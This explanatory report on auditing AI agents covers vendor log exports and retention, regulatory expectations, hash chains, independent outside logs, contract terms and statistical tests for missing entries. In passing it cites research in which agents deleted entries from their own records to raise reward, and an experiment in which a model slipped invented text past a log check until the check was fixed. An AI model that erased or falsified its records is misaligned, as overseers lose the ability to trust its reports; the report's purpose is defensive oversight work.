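OpenAI sometimes omits a record to protect the user. ChatGPT agent works in a virtual browser and takes screenshots to see the page. OpenAI says it stops taking them when a user takes control, for example to log in. This keeps passwords out of the record but also leaves no screenshots of anything else the user does before handing control back.

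### Microsoft's Copilot

Microsoft had an advantage because its customers already used its audit service, Purview, for email and documents. A Purview entry for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, shows who used it, when and in which application, and which files it drew on. Administrators retrieve the text of the prompt and reply with a separate search tool, because the audit entry does not include it. In November 2025 Microsoft announced Agent 365, a product for registering and monitoring a company's agents, including those from other vendors.

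In August 2025 a security researcher reported that Copilot's audit log could omit files that Copilot had used. Microsoft fixed the fault without customers having to install anything, and it did not plan to notify them. A company that had archived its Copilot logs before the fix might therefore not have known that they could be incomplete.

### How long the records last, and who can get them

| Agent | What a customer could export in 2026 | How long the vendor keeps it | Plan required |
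|---|---|---|---|
| Cowork on an employee's computer | Transcripts from August; event stream | Transcripts: six years by default | Enterprise for transcripts, Team or Enterprise for events |
| Cowork in the cloud | Transcripts from August; event stream | Transcripts: no default limit | Enterprise for transcripts, Team or Enterprise for events |
| OpenAI's workspace agents | Logs of runs, triggers, connectors and memory | 30 days | Enterprise or Edu |
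| OpenAI's Atlas (July) | No compliance logs | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Retention periods differ widely. OpenAI deletes log entries after 30 days, so if an agent sent the wrong file on 6 March 2026 and the company found out in May, OpenAI would have deleted the entry a month earlier. The company would have the entry only if it had been downloading its logs continuously, as OpenAI recommends. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems under their control for six months, far longer than OpenAI's 30 days.

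Anthropic's customers can shorten the six-year period to as little as 30 days. Organisations that set up Claude to comply with US health privacy rules get 30 days at most, so a hospital has much less time to retrieve a transcript than an advertising agency does.

People can also delete some records indirectly. When Claude starts a cloud session from a chat, deleting the chat deletes the session's transcript. For the agent that works in Slack, deleting the Slack channel has the same effect. This would not be allowed in a drug laboratory under Part 11's standard that people should not be able to erase the record of their own work. Transcripts of sessions on employees' computers are better protected, since deleting a conversation in a Microsoft or Google add-in does not delete Anthropic's copy.

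Recording also has to be on before the activity a buyer may later need to audit. Anthropic captures computer-based sessions only while the customer has the Compliance API enabled. In a training course for administrators, it warns that if employees use the agent before recording starts, the missing records can't be filled in later. The Commerce Department learned only after an intrusion that Microsoft's premium logs had the same limitation.

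Even a customer that has switched everything on can lose records while copying them. Anthropic explains that a new session takes a few minutes to become searchable, so a program that collects transcripts at noon might not see a short session that ended at 11:59. If the program next runs at one o'clock and collects only sessions active since noon, it misses that session permanently. Anthropic advises overlapping the time windows. The default export also cuts off each tool input at 10,000 bytes, although customers can request about a hundred times as much.

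Vendors may change the export. On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released a new system for conversation logs and announced that it would remove the old route on 5 June. Customers who did not rebuild their connection within those three months would stop receiving the records.

OpenAI and Anthropic reserve their fullest records for Enterprise plans, though OpenAI also provides them to universities. Microsoft once similarly sold its detailed email log only with its premium licences. Since February 2026, Anthropic has let any organisation, including small companies, buy an Enterprise plan online. Its Team plan includes Cowork and its event stream but not the transcripts, and ChatGPT Business includes workspace agents but not the compliance logs.

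Companies that use Claude through other routes may get fewer records. The transcripts exclude sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. A company that builds its own agent on Anthropic's models and has no Enterprise plan can retrieve a feed of account activity but no transcripts, so it has to keep the log in its own harness.

### What banks and other regulated buyers ask for

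The best-known public demand from a large buyer came in April 2025, when Patrick Opet, JPMorgan Chase's chief information security officer, published an open letter to the bank's suppliers. Opet asked them to put security ahead of rushing out new features, enable it by default, and provide continuous evidence that their controls work instead of relying on annual compliance checks. Few buyers have more bargaining power than JPMorgan, but the letter was about software services in general. It did not specify what an agent's log should contain, so a supplier could agree with all of it and still sell an agent that doesn't record approvals.

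Financial supervisors have made more specific suggestions, but have not made them mandatory. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, suggested that firms consider storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version they used and when, and finding ways to track agents' actions and decisions. A brokerage could write each suggestion into its vendor contracts.

Banks have less guidance to cite because US banking regulators left out generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" when they revised their guidance on managing model risk in April 2026. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) points out that other law still applies. A US lender that turns down an applicant must give its actual, specific reasons, so it must be able to reconstruct the decision even if software agents did most of the work.

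They describe agents that checked the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. The system resolved about four in five cases on the same day, while manual checks had taken several days. Internal auditors then found that the system had logged the agents' tool calls, but that nobody could trace those calls to specific applications.

When writing a specification, it is easy to overlook the need for a case number in each log entry. A log might show that an agent looked up a credit file at 10:02 and an address at 10:03. If the system was handling fifty applications at the time and the entries carry no case number, the lender can't tell which applicant the lookups affected, so it can't use the log to answer a complaint even though every action was recorded.

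The auditors also found that the agents had been consulting an outdated policy and asking for extra checks on customers who no longer needed them. A reviewer could detect this from the records only if they showed which version of the policy an agent had read for each case. Guda and colleagues concluded that the main audit evidence had to come from the messages between agents rather than the calls to the models. Their findings come from one deployment, described by people who worked on it, but none of the agent frameworks used there could adequately record each decision without extra software.

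Cowork's transcripts have a similar limitation. They have no field for a customer's case number, whether the session ran on an employee's computer or in the cloud. For cloud sessions, Anthropic has a separate list that gives each session's project, which helps if a firm keeps one project per case. In November 2026 Anthropic began letting some Enterprise customers tag projects with client or matter codes to track spending. A law firm could also use these tags to find a client's cloud sessions, but it would have to match the tags to the sessions itself.

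Software developers have the same problem with code, because a program's history shows what changed but not which agent session changed it. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a signed record that links each change to the sessions that produced it. They work for JFrog, a company that sells tools for managing software releases, and they report no results from using the system. Their format requires the name of an accountable owner but makes it optional to list the models used and the people who reviewed the change. A buyer who only required records in this format could therefore receive valid records that omit both.

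The European drafts described earlier give drug makers the most detailed list of requirements to copy, but would allow them to use language models only for less critical tasks.

### Certificates and published safety information

Many business buyers ask for a certificate instead of writing their own requirements. A common one is a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a service company's security controls. A vendor can leave a new agent out of the report's scope. OpenAI stated that Atlas was outside both its SOC 2 report and its certificates under international standards. A buyer who checked only that OpenAI had a SOC 2 report would not have known that Atlas was excluded.

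In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also arranges insurance for agents, introduced AIUC-1, a certification designed for agents. The vendor pays for certification. An outside auditor reviews the vendor's policies and controls, and testers try to make the agent leak data, give harmful or false answers, or misuse its tools. They repeat the tests during the year because agents change, which is an improvement on the three-year certificates that defence contractors receive.

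The link with insurance could make the scheme stricter, since an insurer loses money when it approves a bad agent. But the insurer also needs vendors as customers, and there are not yet enough claims to show which incentive is stronger. The standard requires the agent's activity to be logged. A buyer should still ask to see how the auditor checked this, because a test of whether an agent leaks data doesn't show whether its log is complete.

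Buyers can learn little from what most vendors publish. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which academic researchers released in February 2026, examined 30 prominent agents. The developers of 25 had published no results from their own safety tests, and 23 had no public information on testing by outsiders. For many business products, the researchers could not tell from public sources whether anyone could monitor an individual run. Vendors may show customers more in private, and the index predates changes such as Cowork's transcripts.

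Anthropic publishes the full format of its transcripts, so a prospective customer can look for missing fields before negotiating. OpenAI shows the documentation for its compliance interface only to people signed in to an Enterprise or Edu workspace. A company that wants to compare the two before signing a contract has to ask OpenAI's sales staff for the list of fields.

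## How a buyer can test whether an agent's records are complete

A buyer can see which fields are missing from a vendor's log by reading its format, but needs a test to find out whether whole entries are missing, because a log with a gap can look exactly like a complete one. The public agency that wants to buy the document agent can put such a test in its contract, provided it controls at least one record that the vendor doesn't write.

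### What a hash chain can detect

Each link of a hash chain is h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i), where e_i is entry number i and H is the hash function.

Suppose an agent sends emails A, B, C and D. If the software logs all four and someone later deletes C, the hash stored with D no longer matches the entry before it, and the check fails. But if the software never logs C, it calculates D's hash from B's and the check passes, even if the entries are signed.

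A buyer can strengthen the chain by keeping a checkpoint, which is its own copy of a recent hash.

| What happens | Hash chain alone | Chain plus the buyer's checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deletes an entry from the middle | Detects it | Detects it |
| The vendor edits an entry and recalculates all later hashes | Misses it | Detects it if the entry predates the checkpoint |
| The newest entries disappear | Misses it | Detects it if they predate the checkpoint |
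| The software never writes the entry | Misses it | Misses it |

In an example from *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026), an agent gets permission to refund $450 and pays it, but the database then crashes and loses its last few seconds of writes. After the restart, the chain of records is shorter but still verifies, so an auditor finds neither the refund's record nor any sign that one is missing. Shaw reproduced this in tests of Oathpost, a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may go ahead. With the database set to confirm entries before saving them to disk, crashes in five runs lost seven decisions that the service had already returned, and every chain still verified.

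Oathpost's normal design saves the record before it answers the agent. Shaw ran it 70 times while crashing, freezing or disconnecting its parts, and found a record for every decision it returned. By default, however, if the service doesn't answer, the agent's call goes ahead and leaves only a note that it ran without a decision. A customer that wants such calls blocked has to choose the stricter setting.

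*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents and lists completeness as a non-goal.

### The Hearsay experiment

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate faults, in which the harness itself writes a false record. They gave a coding agent called aider a hash chain over its own log, then made it leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain flagged none of these 28 faults, while a log kept outside the harness flagged them all.

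A separate process wrote the outside log at two points that no harness can avoid. It recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, and every program the harness started or file it changed. Entries found only in the outside log had been omitted from the harness's record, while entries found only in the harness's record had been invented or changed.

The comparison also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and did not save the reply or the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records omitted rejected replies in this way, though each record looked orderly and contained nothing false.

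In a stricter test, the researchers set their comparison rules before the records existed. Comparing the records with the outside log caught 64 of 66 planted alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. With only the harness's record, the best AI model noticed about half of the alterations, and panels of three people noticed 37 percent. An agency therefore can't make up for a missing independent record by hiring careful reviewers.

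The outside log has to record the effects of the agent's actions as well as the messages to and from the model. In another test, the harness reported a failed software test as passed, both to the model and in its own log, so the record of the model's traffic contained the same false result. Only the record of how the test program had ended showed the failure. For an email agent, the mail gateway provides that kind of evidence.

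All of this evidence comes from coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes, and email agents may lose records in other ways. But Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software. A buyer should therefore expect to supply its own independent record.

### A purchase requirement for the email agent

Suppose the vendor hosts the document agent, while the agency runs its own authorization server and mail gateway. The agency needs a claim that it can test against named records, and one that is within the vendor's power to keep. Compliance with policy P-7 depends partly on the agency's own staff, who approve the grants. The vendor can fairly answer for a narrower claim:

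*For each calendar month, the agent log contains exactly one entry for every email the agent sent to an outside address, and that entry agrees with the gateway's record.*

The contract then specifies what each log must hold.

| Field | Agent log (vendor) | Grant log (agency's authorization server) | Delivery log (agency's gateway) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email identifier | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grant number | Yes | Yes | No |
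| Recipient and attachment hash | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person who approved | No | Yes | No |
| Time | Of the tool call | Of the approval | Of the delivery |
| Outcome (delivered, refused or failed) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model, harness and email tool versions | Yes | No | No |

The remaining terms could read as follows:

- **Access.** The vendor delivers each entry, in an open format, to storage the agency controls within 24 hours. The agency may share it with an auditor.
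- **Retention.** The agency keeps all three logs for 24 months. The vendor keeps its own copy for 90 days, so that it can resend entries lost in transfer.
- **Failure to log.** If the agent cannot write an entry, it does not send the email.
- **Acceptance test.** The agency has the agent send at least 299 outside emails for each kind of use in the test plan, then matches the logs. One missing entry is a failure. The agency repeats the test before renewal and after any major change to the model or harness.
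- **Remedy.** The agency pays nothing until the agent passes. If entries go missing later, the vendor explains the cause within five working days, fixes it within 30 days and pays for a new test. The agency may suspend the agent in the meantime, and may terminate without penalty after a second failure within a year.

The periods are only examples. The remedy should apply even if the unlogged email was harmless, because otherwise the agency would have to prove harm, and the missing entry might be the only evidence. If the contract also sets damages, a fixed sum is safer than a percentage of the price, because the price of a heavily discounted product may be close to zero. The vendor shouldn't be liable for gaps that the agency's own gateway caused.

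Two of the agency's settings matter as much as the contract. The agent needs a mail account that no person uses, because otherwise a member of staff might have sent an unlogged email. The agency also has to block other ways for the agent to send messages, such as a webmail page in its browser. Zhao suggests having the gateway check the grant before delivering an email, which would stop an unapproved message instead of only recording it.

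The agency has to rely on the vendor for the version fields, because neither of the agency's systems can detect which model is running. The model's developer may have its own record. Dai and colleagues retrieved one developer's stored copies of 708 model calls and found that each matched their outside log exactly. An agency could require the vendor to obtain such copies for a sample of emails.

### Matching the logs in both directions

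Comparing totals isn't enough. If the gateway shows 200 deliveries and the agent log has 200 entries, the agent may still have failed to log one email and logged another that never left. The agency has to match individual records:

1. For each delivery in the gateway log, look for the agent log entry with the same identifier. A delivery without an entry is a possible omission.
2. For each agent log entry marked as delivered, look for the delivery. An entry without one may be an invention, a message that failed, or an email that left by another route.
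3. For each pair, compare the recipient and attachment hash, then check that a grant approved before sending covers both.

A log entry with no matching delivery doesn't prove dishonesty. In Shaw's tests, 3.6 percent of Oathpost's decisions reached the client after it had stopped waiting, so the log listed permissions for calls that may never have run. The requirement includes an outcome field for this reason. The agency should also allow for emails delivered just after the month ends, since the gateway may deliver an email on 1 April that the agent logged just before midnight on 31 March.

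A check that matches an agent's log against outside records should count each record only once. Dai and colleagues asked a model with access to their rules to slip invented text past their check. All 35 attempts that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded, because the check tested only whether the sentence had ever occurred. After the researchers changed it so that each outside record could match only one entry, all 50 attempts in a new round failed. Similarly, if an agent sent the same document to the same person twice but logged it once, a loose check would match both deliveries to the single entry and miss the omission.

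The identifier has to be exact, and the email tool should generate it without any input from the model. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used several incomplete logs to estimate how many actions an agent had taken. In one set of simulations, the 95 percent interval contained the true number 95 percent of the time when records were matched by exact identifiers, but only 40 percent of the time when they were matched by what each action did.

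The gateway's log can lose entries too. If the two logs lose entries independently, the buyer can use their overlap to estimate how many emails are missing from both. Suppose the agent log has 180 emails, the gateway log has 190, and 171 appear in both. The estimated total is 180 × 190 / 171 = 200. The two logs together contain 199 different emails, so about one is missing from both.

Theodoro tested a method based on this calculation on a live system by repeatedly shutting down the components that carried its logs. The method's interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 usable runs. Including the 23 runs that Theodoro set aside as failures would bring the result just below the study's 90 percent target. The method also fails without warning when losses are related. In simulations, raising the loss rate by a fifth for actions that one of the logs could not record cut the share of intervals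 containing the true count from 95 to 19 percent. An agency could investigate on the basis of the estimate, but the estimate would be poor grounds for a penalty.

A buyer can also check for gaps in the numbering of records. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes an independent recorder that numbers the actions on each channel consecutively, so a lost entry leaves a visible gap. This check doesn't detect actions that bypass the recorder, because they never receive a number.

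### How many test emails are enough?

Before acceptance there may be no real emails to match, so the agency has to send test emails. Let p be the share of actions that the agent fails to log, and assume that omissions occur at random. The chance that the agent logs one test email is 1 − p, and the chance that it logs all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The test therefore reveals at least one omission with probability

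1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95 percent chance of catching a fault, n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Share of actions unlogged | Test emails needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

To have a 95 percent chance of catching an agent that fails to log a fraction p of its actions, a buyer needs to test about 3 divided by p actions. If the agent fails to log 1 percent of its emails, that means about 300 emails. A demonstration with 50 emails would have only about a 40 percent chance of exposing the failure.

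Passing a test of 299 emails is evidence only that the agent logs more than 99 percent of its emails. If the agency sends 50,000 emails a year, up to 500 could still go unlogged. An agent that misses one email in a thousand would, by chance, fail this test about a quarter of the time, so a vendor that fails should have to find the cause before running the test again.

Once the agent is in use, the agency can match every email against the gateway log instead of sampling. Sampling remains useful for actions that no independent system records, such as edits to files inside the vendor's own product. The tester knows which edits it requested and can open the files to see whether the agent made them.

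### When a passed test means little

The formula assumes that every action is equally likely to go unlogged, but real faults often affect only certain kinds of action. SWE-agent lost replies that contained several tool calls. If the document agent had a similar fault, 299 requests for one email each would produce 299 entries, and the agency would miss the fault. The test plan should therefore list the ways people will use the agent, such as several emails from one request, scheduled tasks, retries after an error, requests from a phone and very large attachments. Each kind of use needs its own 299 emails, so six kinds would take 1,794.

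Omissions also cluster in time. If a fault stops all logging for seven hours straight each month, about 1 percent of emails sent at a steady rate will go unlogged. But if the agency sends all its test emails in one afternoon, the test has about a 2 percent chance of overlapping with the fault, far below the 95 percent in the table. The agency would do better to spread the emails over several weeks and restart parts of the system during the test.

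Deliberate omissions are the hardest to detect by sampling. Theodoro cites research in which agents deleted entries from their own records when doing so raised their reward, sometimes without being told to. Such an agent would have no reason to delete the entry for a routine test email.

The vendor may also recognise the test, as eClinicalWorks allegedly did with its sixteen drug codes. A new account called "audit-test" that sends 299 emails on the agreed date is easy to spot. The agency can instead use ordinary staff accounts and realistic documents, on dates it doesn't tell the vendor. Matching real emails every month protects better, because the vendor can't prepare for them separately.

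### Which standards a contract can cite

A contract can cite several documents on AI logging, but the main technical standards were still drafts in September 2026. According to Zhao, the drafts and guidance available then did not specify which records would settle a particular claim. The agency therefore needs its own field list and matching test.

**ISO/IEC 24970** is the international standard for AI system logging. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* summarises it as setting out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events. It had been at the final-draft stage since the spring, and Zhao found the ISO project record at stage 50.20 from 28 August. An earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), has a notice on its cover that nobody may refer to it as an International Standard before publication.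 A buyer should check whether ISO has since published the standard and, if not, cite the draft by date.

prEN 18229-1 is a European draft standard written to support the EU's AI Act. BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) dates the British draft for comment to 28 May, and Zhao found the European project "under approval" at the end of September. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the standard covers how to implement logging, how to use risk management to choose which events to log, and what users need for monitoring. Because the choice of events depends on a risk assessment, a vendor could probably comply without logging every recipient.

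**The IETF's AI Identity Management System draft** is the working group's successor to the text by Kasselman and colleagues. The July version requires tamper-evident records with these minimum contents:

- the agent's identity, and the user or system it acts for
- the tool or resource, the action requested and the decision
- the time and a shared identifier
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
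- any later withdrawal of permission, with its cause

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an IETF draft, proposes a standard log format for agents. It leaves the retention period to each organisation and sets no test for missing entries. IETF drafts last six months at most and may be cited only as work in progress, and this one was due to expire on 29 September. A contract that names such a draft without copying its text could soon refer to a document that is no longer current.

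**OWASP**, a software security organisation, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Zhao notes that in it OWASP asks for logs of the details that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient, which the IETF list omits. A buyer can cite the Top 10 to show that asking for the recipient to be logged is ordinary.

NIST, the US standards agency, has issued related drafts but no log format. Its draft AI 300-1 covers documentation for datasets and models but not yet for whole systems, and its draft AI 200-2 covers evaluation. In February, NIST also published a concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, NIST asked how organisations can ensure that agents log their actions verifiably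 and how to maintain accountability when a person approves an action. These questions can inform a specification, but they aren't requirements that a vendor can comply with.

### Costs and unanswerable questions

The logs need little storage because they hold a hash of each attachment instead of the file. If an entry takes 2 kilobytes, 100,000 emails a year would need about 600 megabytes across the three logs. Full transcripts take more space. The outside log in the Hearsay study needed 1.08 times the space of the records it checked, but took 2.78 times as much in practice because it kept every rewritten version of some files.

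A system that refuses to act without a record is also slower. In Shaw's tests on a single laptop, writing the record took about 45 percent of the server's time for each decision, and the system could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer before delays became too long. That rate would be ample for an office email agent.

Staff time is likely to be the larger expense. Software can do the matching, but someone has to investigate what it can't match. If the agent sends 10,000 emails a month and 0.5 percent don't match, investigating those 50 cases at 15 minutes each would take 12.5 hours. New matching rules can also produce many false alarms. In one of Dai and colleagues' tests, 37 of 115 unaltered records were still flagged after the exemptions named in advance were applied, and further exemptions reduced this to one. A pilot gives the agency time to add such exemptions,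 but the agency should approve each one itself because it could conceal a real omission.

The logs also create a privacy risk, since they show who wrote to whom and when. In a benefits office's logs, a recipient's address alone may reveal that the person has applied for help. Zhao recommends that the independent record keep only the fields needed to reach a verdict, with limits on access and retention. Kasselman and colleagues advise services to log an identifier or hash instead of a full access token, because an attacker who finds a token in a log may be able to use it. A hash of a document can also prove that the agent sent the approved version, but nobody can learn what the document contained unless the agency has kept a copy.

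Even if all three logs were complete, they couldn't rule out an email sent by a route nobody was monitoring. A person would still have to read a summary to judge whether it disclosed something confidential.

Complete records also can't show what an approver understood. The grant log might show that an employee approved a batch of 12 documents four seconds after it appeared. That suggests the employee didn't read them, but the employee may have read them earlier, and a ten-minute delay wouldn't prove that anyone had read them either. To find out whether approval works as a safeguard, the agency has to test the approvers as well as the agent. It could occasionally submit a harmless request with the wrong recipient and count how many approvers reject it.
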